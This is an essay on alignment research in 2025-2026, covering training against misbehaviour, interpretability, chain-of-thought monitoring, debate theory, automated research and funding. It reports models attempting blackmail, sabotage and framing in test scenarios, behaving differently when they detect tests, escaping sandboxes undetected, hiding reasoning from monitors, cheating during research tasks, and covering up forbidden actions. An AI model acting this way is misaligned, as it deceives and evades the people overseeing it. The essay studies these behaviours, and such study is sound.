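Individual statements suggest that people can do prosaic work for years and still believe the hard problem remains. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) began as a document for his colleagues at Anthropic. He holds the view in the title even though he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also calls the problem unsolved and the field off track, but it is optimistic because it treats alignment as a machine learning problem that researchers can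 study scientifically as models improve. Both accept that alignment is difficult, but the idea that a theory of agents has to come first has lost support. The success of neural networks and MIRI's failed project gave people reasons unrelated to careers to doubt that idea.

Impressions of the wider field contradict each other. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one person thought about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the big problem. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority of them were doing whatever was tractable and comfortable.

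There is some sign of a change among newcomers. BlueDot runs popular introductory courses on AI safety, and according to a commenter who has written an alternative syllabus, it had dropped its agent foundations module by the time of Wentworth's post. In 2026 a commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that the average MATS scholar knew the core arguments for extinction risk well. If that is right, newcomers mostly haven't learned the older view, rather than having rejected it, like Kuhn's science students, who saw few of the problems their teachers had dropped. Asking each year's entrants to state the argument for agent foundations, and then whether they believe it, would show whether they had rejected the view or never learned it.

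### If alignment cannot be solved in time

Some people hold a view that leaves technical researchers with almost nothing to do. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that, on the current course, attempts to build even an AI that merely doesn't kill everyone will fail in practice with present techniques. That goal requires neither a proof of safety nor perfect agreement with human values.

A technical researcher who holds this pessimistic view can hope for a new idea or stop, but the view does suggest work in policy. MIRI (2024) said in its mission and strategy update that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on, and one of its aims was to make an international agreement between major governments more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public in 2025. A pessimist can finish a book, a briefing or a campaign within the period of a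 grant, so the view does offer near-term projects, but in a different profession from technical research.

A survey of technical researchers could also mislead, because it would leave out the pessimists who moved to policy and so show growing confidence even if nobody had changed their mind. It would leave out people like Kulveit's colleagues too, if they left because the money ran out.

A group's pessimism can also make others less willing to believe it. A theorist whom MIRI had once supported wrote in a comment on Wentworth's post that many people took the institute's declaration of defeat to mean that all research of its kind was doomed. MIRI's pessimism could also lead people to reason that if it is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so one "might as well assume they are wrong". This is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, because effort can only help if success is possible, but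 it gives no reason to think that MIRI is wrong. Still, somebody who plans every working day on that assumption may find it hard to distinguish assuming it from believing it. This is the clearest description in the debate of how a lack of projects could turn into disbelief.

Agent foundations lost its main employer in the process. A comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter describes a network for the field that applied for funding on behalf of several former members. The network received only relatively small amounts, and researchers still seemed likely to have to apply individually.

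## What have the main alignment agendas shown in 2025 and 2026?

Defenders of prosaic alignment argue that work on today's models is a step towards aligning far more capable ones. Nobody can test this on those models yet. But researchers in each agenda study an easier problem in place of a harder one, and recent results give some idea of how far success on the easier problem carries over.

| Agenda | Problem people can work on now | Harder problem it stands for |
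|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Stop a model misbehaving in invented scenarios | Make a model behave well in situations nobody tested |
| Interpretability | Explain or change one behaviour of a present model | Detect the aims of a model that may be hiding them |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it works | Oversee a model that can think without writing |
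| Theory | Prove theorems about idealised agents | Know how real, highly capable agents will behave |

### Training on the test, and training on something else

In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, a model reads a company's emails, which show that a man is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. When researchers ran tests of this kind in 2025, models from across the industry sometimes attempted blackmail.

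Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to train this behavior out of Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They give the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
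|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations similar to the test had surprisingly little effect. Examples that gave good reasons had a much larger effect. Examples in which the model advised a user worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, even though the model never faced a dilemma of its own in them.

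Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader automated assessment that didn't resemble the training. Released models show a similar difference. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

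The successful method also depended on a rewriting step. Claude wrote the advice itself, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and nearly all the benefit disappeared.

Training on documents also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories in which AI characters behave admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training on good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. This may help to explain why documents matter. A set of good actions is usually compatible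 with several motives, and the documents seem to influence which one the model learns.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier results from Kutasov and colleagues, who reported that some methods generalised and others didn't, and recommended the ones that did. Lindsey was describing what usually happens, and their successes show that good generalisation is possible.

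A result can also fail to carry over from one model to another. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved a model's scores on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

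When researchers chose the training well, success on the tests has therefore carried over to other tests. The evidence from real use is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have recently carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the new training techniques on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the techniques probably didn't prevent these incidents. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards, and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

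A model that behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar situations. This limit applies only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

### Why interpretability teams changed direction

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at detecting tests. Lindsey's team compared a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted this pattern as the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

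Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use this episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to explain why their team at Google DeepMind changed its goals. The team had wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The test-awareness result needed only a partial understanding of Sonnet 4.5, and it repaired a safety test that had stopped working.

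Nanda and colleagues were also disappointed with the old approach. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a model's internal activity as a short list of features from a large dictionary. They hoped each feature would mean something to a person. Researchers scored the method by how short the lists were and how accurately they reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a description had to be to count as understanding. In the six months after an influential paper on the method, the team learned little about whether it would work.

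The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things, and they didn't beat the simple pair of prompts at suppressing test awareness. They were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model was planning ahead. The team cut back its work on them because the benefits didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

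This case supports both sides of the argument about tractability. A convenient score kept researchers working on a line of research without showing whether they were getting closer to their goal, much as critics of measurable work would expect. But researchers discovered the problem through more measurable work. Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly say they should lie, which would do very well on the benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

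Their advice also includes an unusually explicit rule for dropping work without near-term projects. They suggest exploring a new idea for a limited time, ideally about two weeks in their own case, and moving on if no proxy task turns up. If the best available tasks are extremely limited, they usually recommend waiting for more capable models. Waiting made sense for test awareness, because researchers could hardly study it in models that didn't notice tests, but it would be a bad rule for a problem that becomes testable only once a model is already dangerous.

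Nanda and colleagues stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, though they can't rule out that it would work with more time and money, and they call it one bet among several. They wanted faster feedback, and they also had technical reasons to doubt the approach. The errors in sparse autoencoders show no sign of going away, and networks often compensate when an experimenter disables a part, which makes the results hard to interpret.

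Readers of the post disagreed about the change. One objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and worried that planning for impact discourages this kind of science. Another, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable but thanked Nanda for admitting it, and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." If that is true, outsiders will often see that researchers have left an agenda without learning whether it failed or merely became inconvenient.

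A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Over the past year it had shifted its main focus from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science on how models think and generalise. Lindsey attributes the shift more to demand for this work than to disappointment with the earlier effort. Models now misbehave in ways that need investigating, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also expects models' written reasoning to become less informative, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activity directly.

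*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model describes a piece of activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers then used other methods to corroborate these findings.

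They needed to, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. AI agents that used the descriptions did beat agents without them on a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model. This is real progress on auditing, but it is weaker evidence about a future model that conceals its aims, because nobody would have introduced the flaw deliberately and there might be no second method to check the answer.

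### Reading a model's reasoning while it lasts

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is probably the most workable form of oversight found so far, since it requires little more than a person or another model that can read English. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might be fragile.

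The warning now looks right. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people might lose the ability to monitor AI systems. By December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had measured the properties that monitors depend on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

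According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often they leave content out without being told to.

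AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach. The monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the model was asked to escape, the result is weaker evidence of what it would choose to do than of what it can do.

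OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes. Models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

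According to the scaling laws, language models get better at predicting text when they are trained with more computing power. If OpenAI's result holds, the progress that made these models useful is also weakening the easiest way to supervise them. A company might agree to use less of the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to control its reasoning, but it is unlikely to give up better pretraining.

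So researchers were right that reading a model's reasoning works on present models, but it may not work on later ones. The people working on the method said from the start that it might not last, and they or others in the field then measured its decline, so this isn't a simple case of a field deceiving itself with easy work. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper, also worked on the OpenAI study. Lindsey's team has already changed its plans in response. But according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods are not yet a full replacement, so the field knows about the problem but doesn't have a solution.

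### What theorists proved

Theory has produced fewer results, but some are precise. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that, in a simplified setting, an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without having learned how its environment works.

The proof shows how to recover the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose you want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. You give the agent the goal of pressing the lever 100 times and having the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. You design the task so that the agent's first move reveals which option it has chosen, then repeat it with 31, 32 and so on. If the door opens 40 per cent of the time, a competent agent will change its choice at about 40. Doing this for every action in every situation gives you a model of the environment.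 The estimates improve as the agent handles longer goals and makes fewer mistakes. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that pursues only the next step.

That is useful for alignment because it shows that capable agents must have knowledge an overseer could in principle extract, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal you give it. It doesn't cover what an agent wants, and an agent with aims of its own might answer the lever questions dishonestly.

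In earlier versions of debate, a form of scalable oversight, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into a thousand plausible steps. An honest opponent might know that something was wrong but be unable to find the faulty step in a reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the rules. One debater splits the claim into smaller ones, the other estimates the probability of each, and the first then has to challenge particular estimates. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided the answer doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

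This fixes a specific flaw that had held back an agenda. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the arguments people care about are stable enough to meet the condition. The theorem also doesn't make human judges reliable on the small claims left at the end.

Theorems of this kind have a different weakness from experiments on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues' results hold for some real models, but they can't say how far the results extend to more capable ones. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers an agent of any capability, but only if it meets conditions that a real system may not satisfy. Both theorems are also finished, publishable results, so theory does not always lack near-term projects. They are still far from the general account of goals and reasoning that agent foundations set out to find.

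### When AI agents do the research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, the agents tried to cheat 2.4 per cent of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

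Models were much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. It matched the experts on about 55 pairs, while guessing would match them on about 46, a gap only just larger than luck would easily explain. Newer models showed no better judgement when Sarah Wang reran the test in November, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

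*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. If alignment researchers overvalue measurable work, a model with a perfect score would overvalue it too.

These results suggest that automation could strengthen selection for measurable problems, though nobody has yet measured the effect. With enough computation, an agent can try a method, check the score and try again thousands of times, but only if the problem has a score. Suppose a field completes 80 measurable projects a year and 20 that are hard to measure. If agents multiply the output of measurable projects by 20 and of hard-to-measure projects by 1.5, the field will complete 1,600 of the first kind and 30 of the second. The hard-to-measure share will fall from 20 per cent to under 2 per cent, even though the field completes more of those projects than before.

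How much this matters depends on how researchers, employers and funders respond. If agents can fix well-defined failures, human researchers could leave that work to them and spend their time on problems nobody knows how to score. But if employers and funders keep judging researchers by how many results they produce, a young researcher will do better by supervising many agents than by thinking about a hard question.

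AI could also make theory more tractable, though this is again an inference. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several hardness hypotheses in a field where the best specialists had made little progress for decades. A proof checker such as Lean gives an agent a clear signal that a proof is correct, which most theoretical alignment research has lacked. A theorist with a precise conjecture about idealised agents might now get a proof or a counterexample within days, and a student could write a thesis on a question that would once have taken a career.

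Faster proofs from AI would most help theorists who already know what they want to prove. Suppose someone spends 70 per cent of their time on proofs and the rest on finding the right definitions. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the whole job goes a little more than three times faster, because finding definitions takes as long as before. In agent foundations, the share of time spent on definitions may be much larger, since people still disagree about what an agent or a goal is.

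A proof checker can't verify that a definition captures what its author meant. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never interferes with its off switch, and an AI system quickly finds a formally correct proof that some design meets this definition. The agent could satisfy the definition and still persuade everyone in the room that there is no reason to press the switch.

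## How can one judge and support an agenda that has no near-term project?

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two alignment agendas, which cost the same. Agenda A has an 80 per cent chance of producing a result during the grant, and that result would have a 5 per cent chance of bearing on the main problem, how to align systems far more capable than today's. Agenda B has only a 10 per cent chance of producing a result, but that result would have a 50 per cent chance of bearing on the main problem. If the funder considers only the chance of a result, A looks eight times better. If the funder multiplies the two chances, A has a 4 per cent chance of producing a result that bears on the main problem and B has a 5 per cent chance, so B is slightly better.

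B's lead disappears with small changes to the guesses.

| Guesses | Expected relevance of A | Expected relevance of B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B has a 5% chance of a result | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| A's results have a 10% chance of bearing on the main problem | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| B's results have an 80% chance of bearing on it | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If each of the four original guesses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction (but not above 100 per cent), B might be worth anywhere from an eighth as much as A to twenty times as much. Experience would improve only two of the guesses, because after a hundred grants of each kind the funder would know roughly how often A and B produce results, but not how often those results matter for systems that nobody has built. Funders who count results can at least check their numbers.

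B is riskier for a researcher than for a funder who can support many people. After three B projects, a researcher has a 73 per cent chance of having no results, compared with less than 1 per cent after three A projects. Someone who agrees that B is better may still choose A to stay employed. A funder who pays twenty people to try independent versions of B has an 88 per cent chance of at least one result.

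This arithmetic doesn't justify funding every idea that has produced nothing, because anyone can claim a 50 per cent chance of mattering. Suppose fifty applicants all claim B's numbers for their proposals, but only one proposal deserves them, and results from the others have a 1 per cent chance of bearing on the main problem. A grant to one of the fifty chosen at random has an expected relevance of about 0.002, a twentieth of A's. The funder would do better than by funding A only if about four in five of the proposals it chose deserved B's numbers. If A is so crowded that another project adds only half as much, two in five would be enough.

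### Telling an unworkable view from an empty one

A funder can start by asking whether a view makes dated predictions. Moravec's 1998 forecast named a decade and an amount of computing power, so people could later check it against computer prices. His earlier ten-year forecast was wrong, but it was also specific enough to test.

The funder can also ask what would make a project possible. Widrow's group could have answered in 1965 that it needed a rule for training a second layer, and Moravec could have named a price. Geoffrey Irving, who works on debate as a way to supervise AI, gives a fairly specific answer in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours, so one thing he needs is a model that stays accurate for longer. Agent foundations researchers have a less specific answer, since they still disagree about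 what an agent or a goal is. "More time" is a poor answer because proponents of an empty view could say the same.

A good view might also explain in advance why rival work will fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 or 2019 he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had argued about whether good behaviour would persist as models grew. Amodei expected it to, and Irving was more doubtful. Anthropic later found in experiments that some kinds of training generalise well and others don't, so either man could claim some support. They would have learned more if they had written down which kinds of training they expected to fail, and in what situations.

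A funder who uses these questions will reject some correct views. William Prout, for example, could not have said in 1815 that his idea about atomic weights needed the discovery of isotopes. The funder will also accept some false views, since chemists who believed in phlogiston had plenty of experiments to propose. The questions are most useful for cutting fifty proposals down to a number that someone can read closely.

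### The Alignment Project

The largest public attempt to broaden alignment research so far is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says it deliberately focused on areas its authors thought the safety community underrated. The fund favored neither theory nor experiment.

The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 per cent of all applications. Governments, companies and charities had by then contributed £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. Some of the winners are theorists from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour might change if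 its designers choose what it remembers. Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

The fund's terms suited people who already had a project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* called for deliverables with a timeline, "clear, tangible outputs" and a team with a track record. Applicants had to pass all five criteria, so strength elsewhere could not make up for a low score on feasibility. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI itself funded them. Funders normally paid monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones, and could ask for some of the money back if a project was left unfinished without a valid reason.

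A mathematician with a precise conjecture can work on these terms, but someone who needs three years to find the right conjecture can't. Biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years. The Alignment Project therefore did more for neglected subjects than for views without projects. That is still valuable, because a view that looks unworkable may turn out to be workable when an economist or a physicist tries it.

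The grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. The fund may also have been a one-off, and a researcher can't plan a career around one grant of at most two years. The government's announcement of the awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

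### A large bet on theory

Several members of the AISI team that ran the fund have since left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for theory and related experiments. They started it with researchers from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to give its research directors substantial freedom over what their teams study. It describes its programme as a set of bets, "all of which could fail", and says that no existing theory nonprofit has changed how companies train their largest models.

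Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. So the extra money doesn't depend on results, which is unusual. It took six weeks to go from a first conversation to a confirmed grant.

Resolution's main argument for acting now is that theory has become more workable. AI systems can now make real progress in mathematics, and Resolution wants to use them to speed up its own work. So the grant is partly a response to tractability, although it looks like support for a view that lacks results. The network for agent foundations received relatively little when it applied for money in 2024, before AI could do much of this work.

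Resolution also doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. If fields select views partly through who trains the next generation, a well-funded institute of senior theorists could leave that part of the problem unsolved.

### Meetings, fellowships and a journal

ILIAD, first held in 2024, is a conference on the mathematics of alignment, including agent foundations and debate. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, and tickets are free. For the third meeting, in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August 2026, Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people. A meeting can't provide researchers with an income, but it can help with the problem in Kitcher's model, where a method needs many workers and nobody gains by switching to it alone. The 1979 meeting that Hinton and Anderson organised helped scattered neural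 network researchers in a similar way.

Iliad, the organisation behind the conference, also pays individuals. Its *Announcing* (2026) describes a three-month research fellowship in London, with $6,000 a month for travel and housing, and courses of three or four weeks. Iliad selects people on "estimated mathematical strength", which a newcomer with no publications can show. Three months is long enough to find out whether one enjoys the work, but probably too short to find an approach to a problem that others have failed to solve for years.

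A six-week residency in 2026 came closer to paying people to look for a project. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into alignment, said in its call for applicants that residents were meant to produce a research proposal, which Iliad would then help them send to funders. Residents didn't need results by the end, but they did need a plan that a funder would accept, so a view that still had no project after six weeks would get no further. Iliad and PIBBSS could test such programmes by comparing what narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants were working on five years later.

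The Alignment Journal, a new publication for foundational work, aims to give theorists the formal publications that its editors say academic careers require and workshops don't provide. Its scope includes any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", as well as failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the researcher can explain the failure. Wentworth's Alice, for example, could now write up why her problem is hard. The editors plan to reject benchmark papers without review. In 2026 they began inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October, so it is too early to know whether hiring committees will value the journal's papers.

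### Prizes and recorded forecasts

A prize lets a funder pay for an answer without first deciding whose approach is promising. It can even go to someone whose grant application every panel would have rejected. But contestants have to support themselves while they work, so a large prize for solving alignment would mostly attract people who already have salaries.

Small prizes for partial ideas avoid some of this difficulty. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the theory group that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice failed to solve. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Contestants only had to suggest a training method that survived the obvious counterexamples, which someone could attempt in a few weeks. The contest therefore created a near-term project where there had seemed to be none, though the problem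 remains unsolved.

Recording forecasts takes little effort and can show whether people whose view offers no near-term project understand the world better than their rivals do. By early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky had recorded forecasts of whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability, someone who had trusted the two men's views of AI progress equally should have moved to about 67 per cent in favour of his. Three independent forecasts that each favoured his view two to one would have moved them to 89 per cent.

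That forecast was about the speed of AI, though, and tells us very little about whether alignment needs a theory of agents. It would be more relevant to have both sides predict which alignment methods will stop working on the next generation of models. If pessimists and optimists give the same answers, the results won't favor either side, so they should look for questions on which they disagree. If they can't find any that will resolve within a few years, the funder has learned that evidence won't settle the matter soon.

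### Asking what researchers believe

Surveys can separate what people think matters from what they work on. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

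| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The specialists did not treat hard problems as unimportant, which is some evidence against the idea that people stop valuing what they can't work on. The biggest gap between importance and tractability was in practical computer security, so theory isn't the only area where progress is hard. But traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the specialists also thought it less directly useful, so they may simply disagree with theorists about what matters.

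O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people to take the survey, and only about a tenth did. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so the eight who rated latent knowledge may already have cared about it. The survey then ranks areas by multiplying the two scores, much as the funder did with A and B. But scores run from 1 to 5, so one area can never be rated more than five times as tractable as another, and the scale could not show that A's chance of a result was eight times B's. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year definition disadvantages long-term work, and they list the important but less tractable areas separately for funders who can wait.

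An earlier survey by AE Studio came closer to asking about belief. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. If that is right, many of them were working on agendas they didn't expect to be enough, as the claim about effort would predict, but they hadn't convinced themselves that the rest of the problem wasn't real.

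In July 2026 the research group CaML asked the public and a panel of 15 researchers about alignment disputes, and its *Community polls on alignment controversies II* promises a comparison of the two groups. But a single survey can't show whether researchers' beliefs change to match what they work on. It would be more informative to ask the same people the same questions every year, including those who have left the field, and to record what each of them is working on.

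### Staying in contact with evidence

A group protected from deadlines may also lose the pressure to find out when it is wrong. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a related complaint from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who argued in March 2026 that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how companies actually train and use their models. He asked theorists for testable predictions and concrete solutions that take account of computing costs. MIRI's failed project shows that an institute can assign many people to work that does not succeed.

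Irving replies that we can't learn everything that matters about much stronger models from today's models, so someone has to work out those cases on paper. That is a good reason to do theory, but his own example also supports Shah. Debate's weakness to long arguments with a hidden flaw first showed up in an experiment at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Theorists later partly fixed the weakness, but they might have missed it without her experiment, which needed no advanced AI.

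Resolution intends to combine experiments and proofs for this reason, using each to catch mistakes the other misses. It also says that finding obstacles that show alignment is hard would be useful. This is reasonable, but if a solution and an obstacle both count as success, its funder should settle in advance what would count as failure. For a five-year grant, the funder and the group could agree that the work has failed if by the fourth year nobody outside the group has used, tested or refuted anything it produced.
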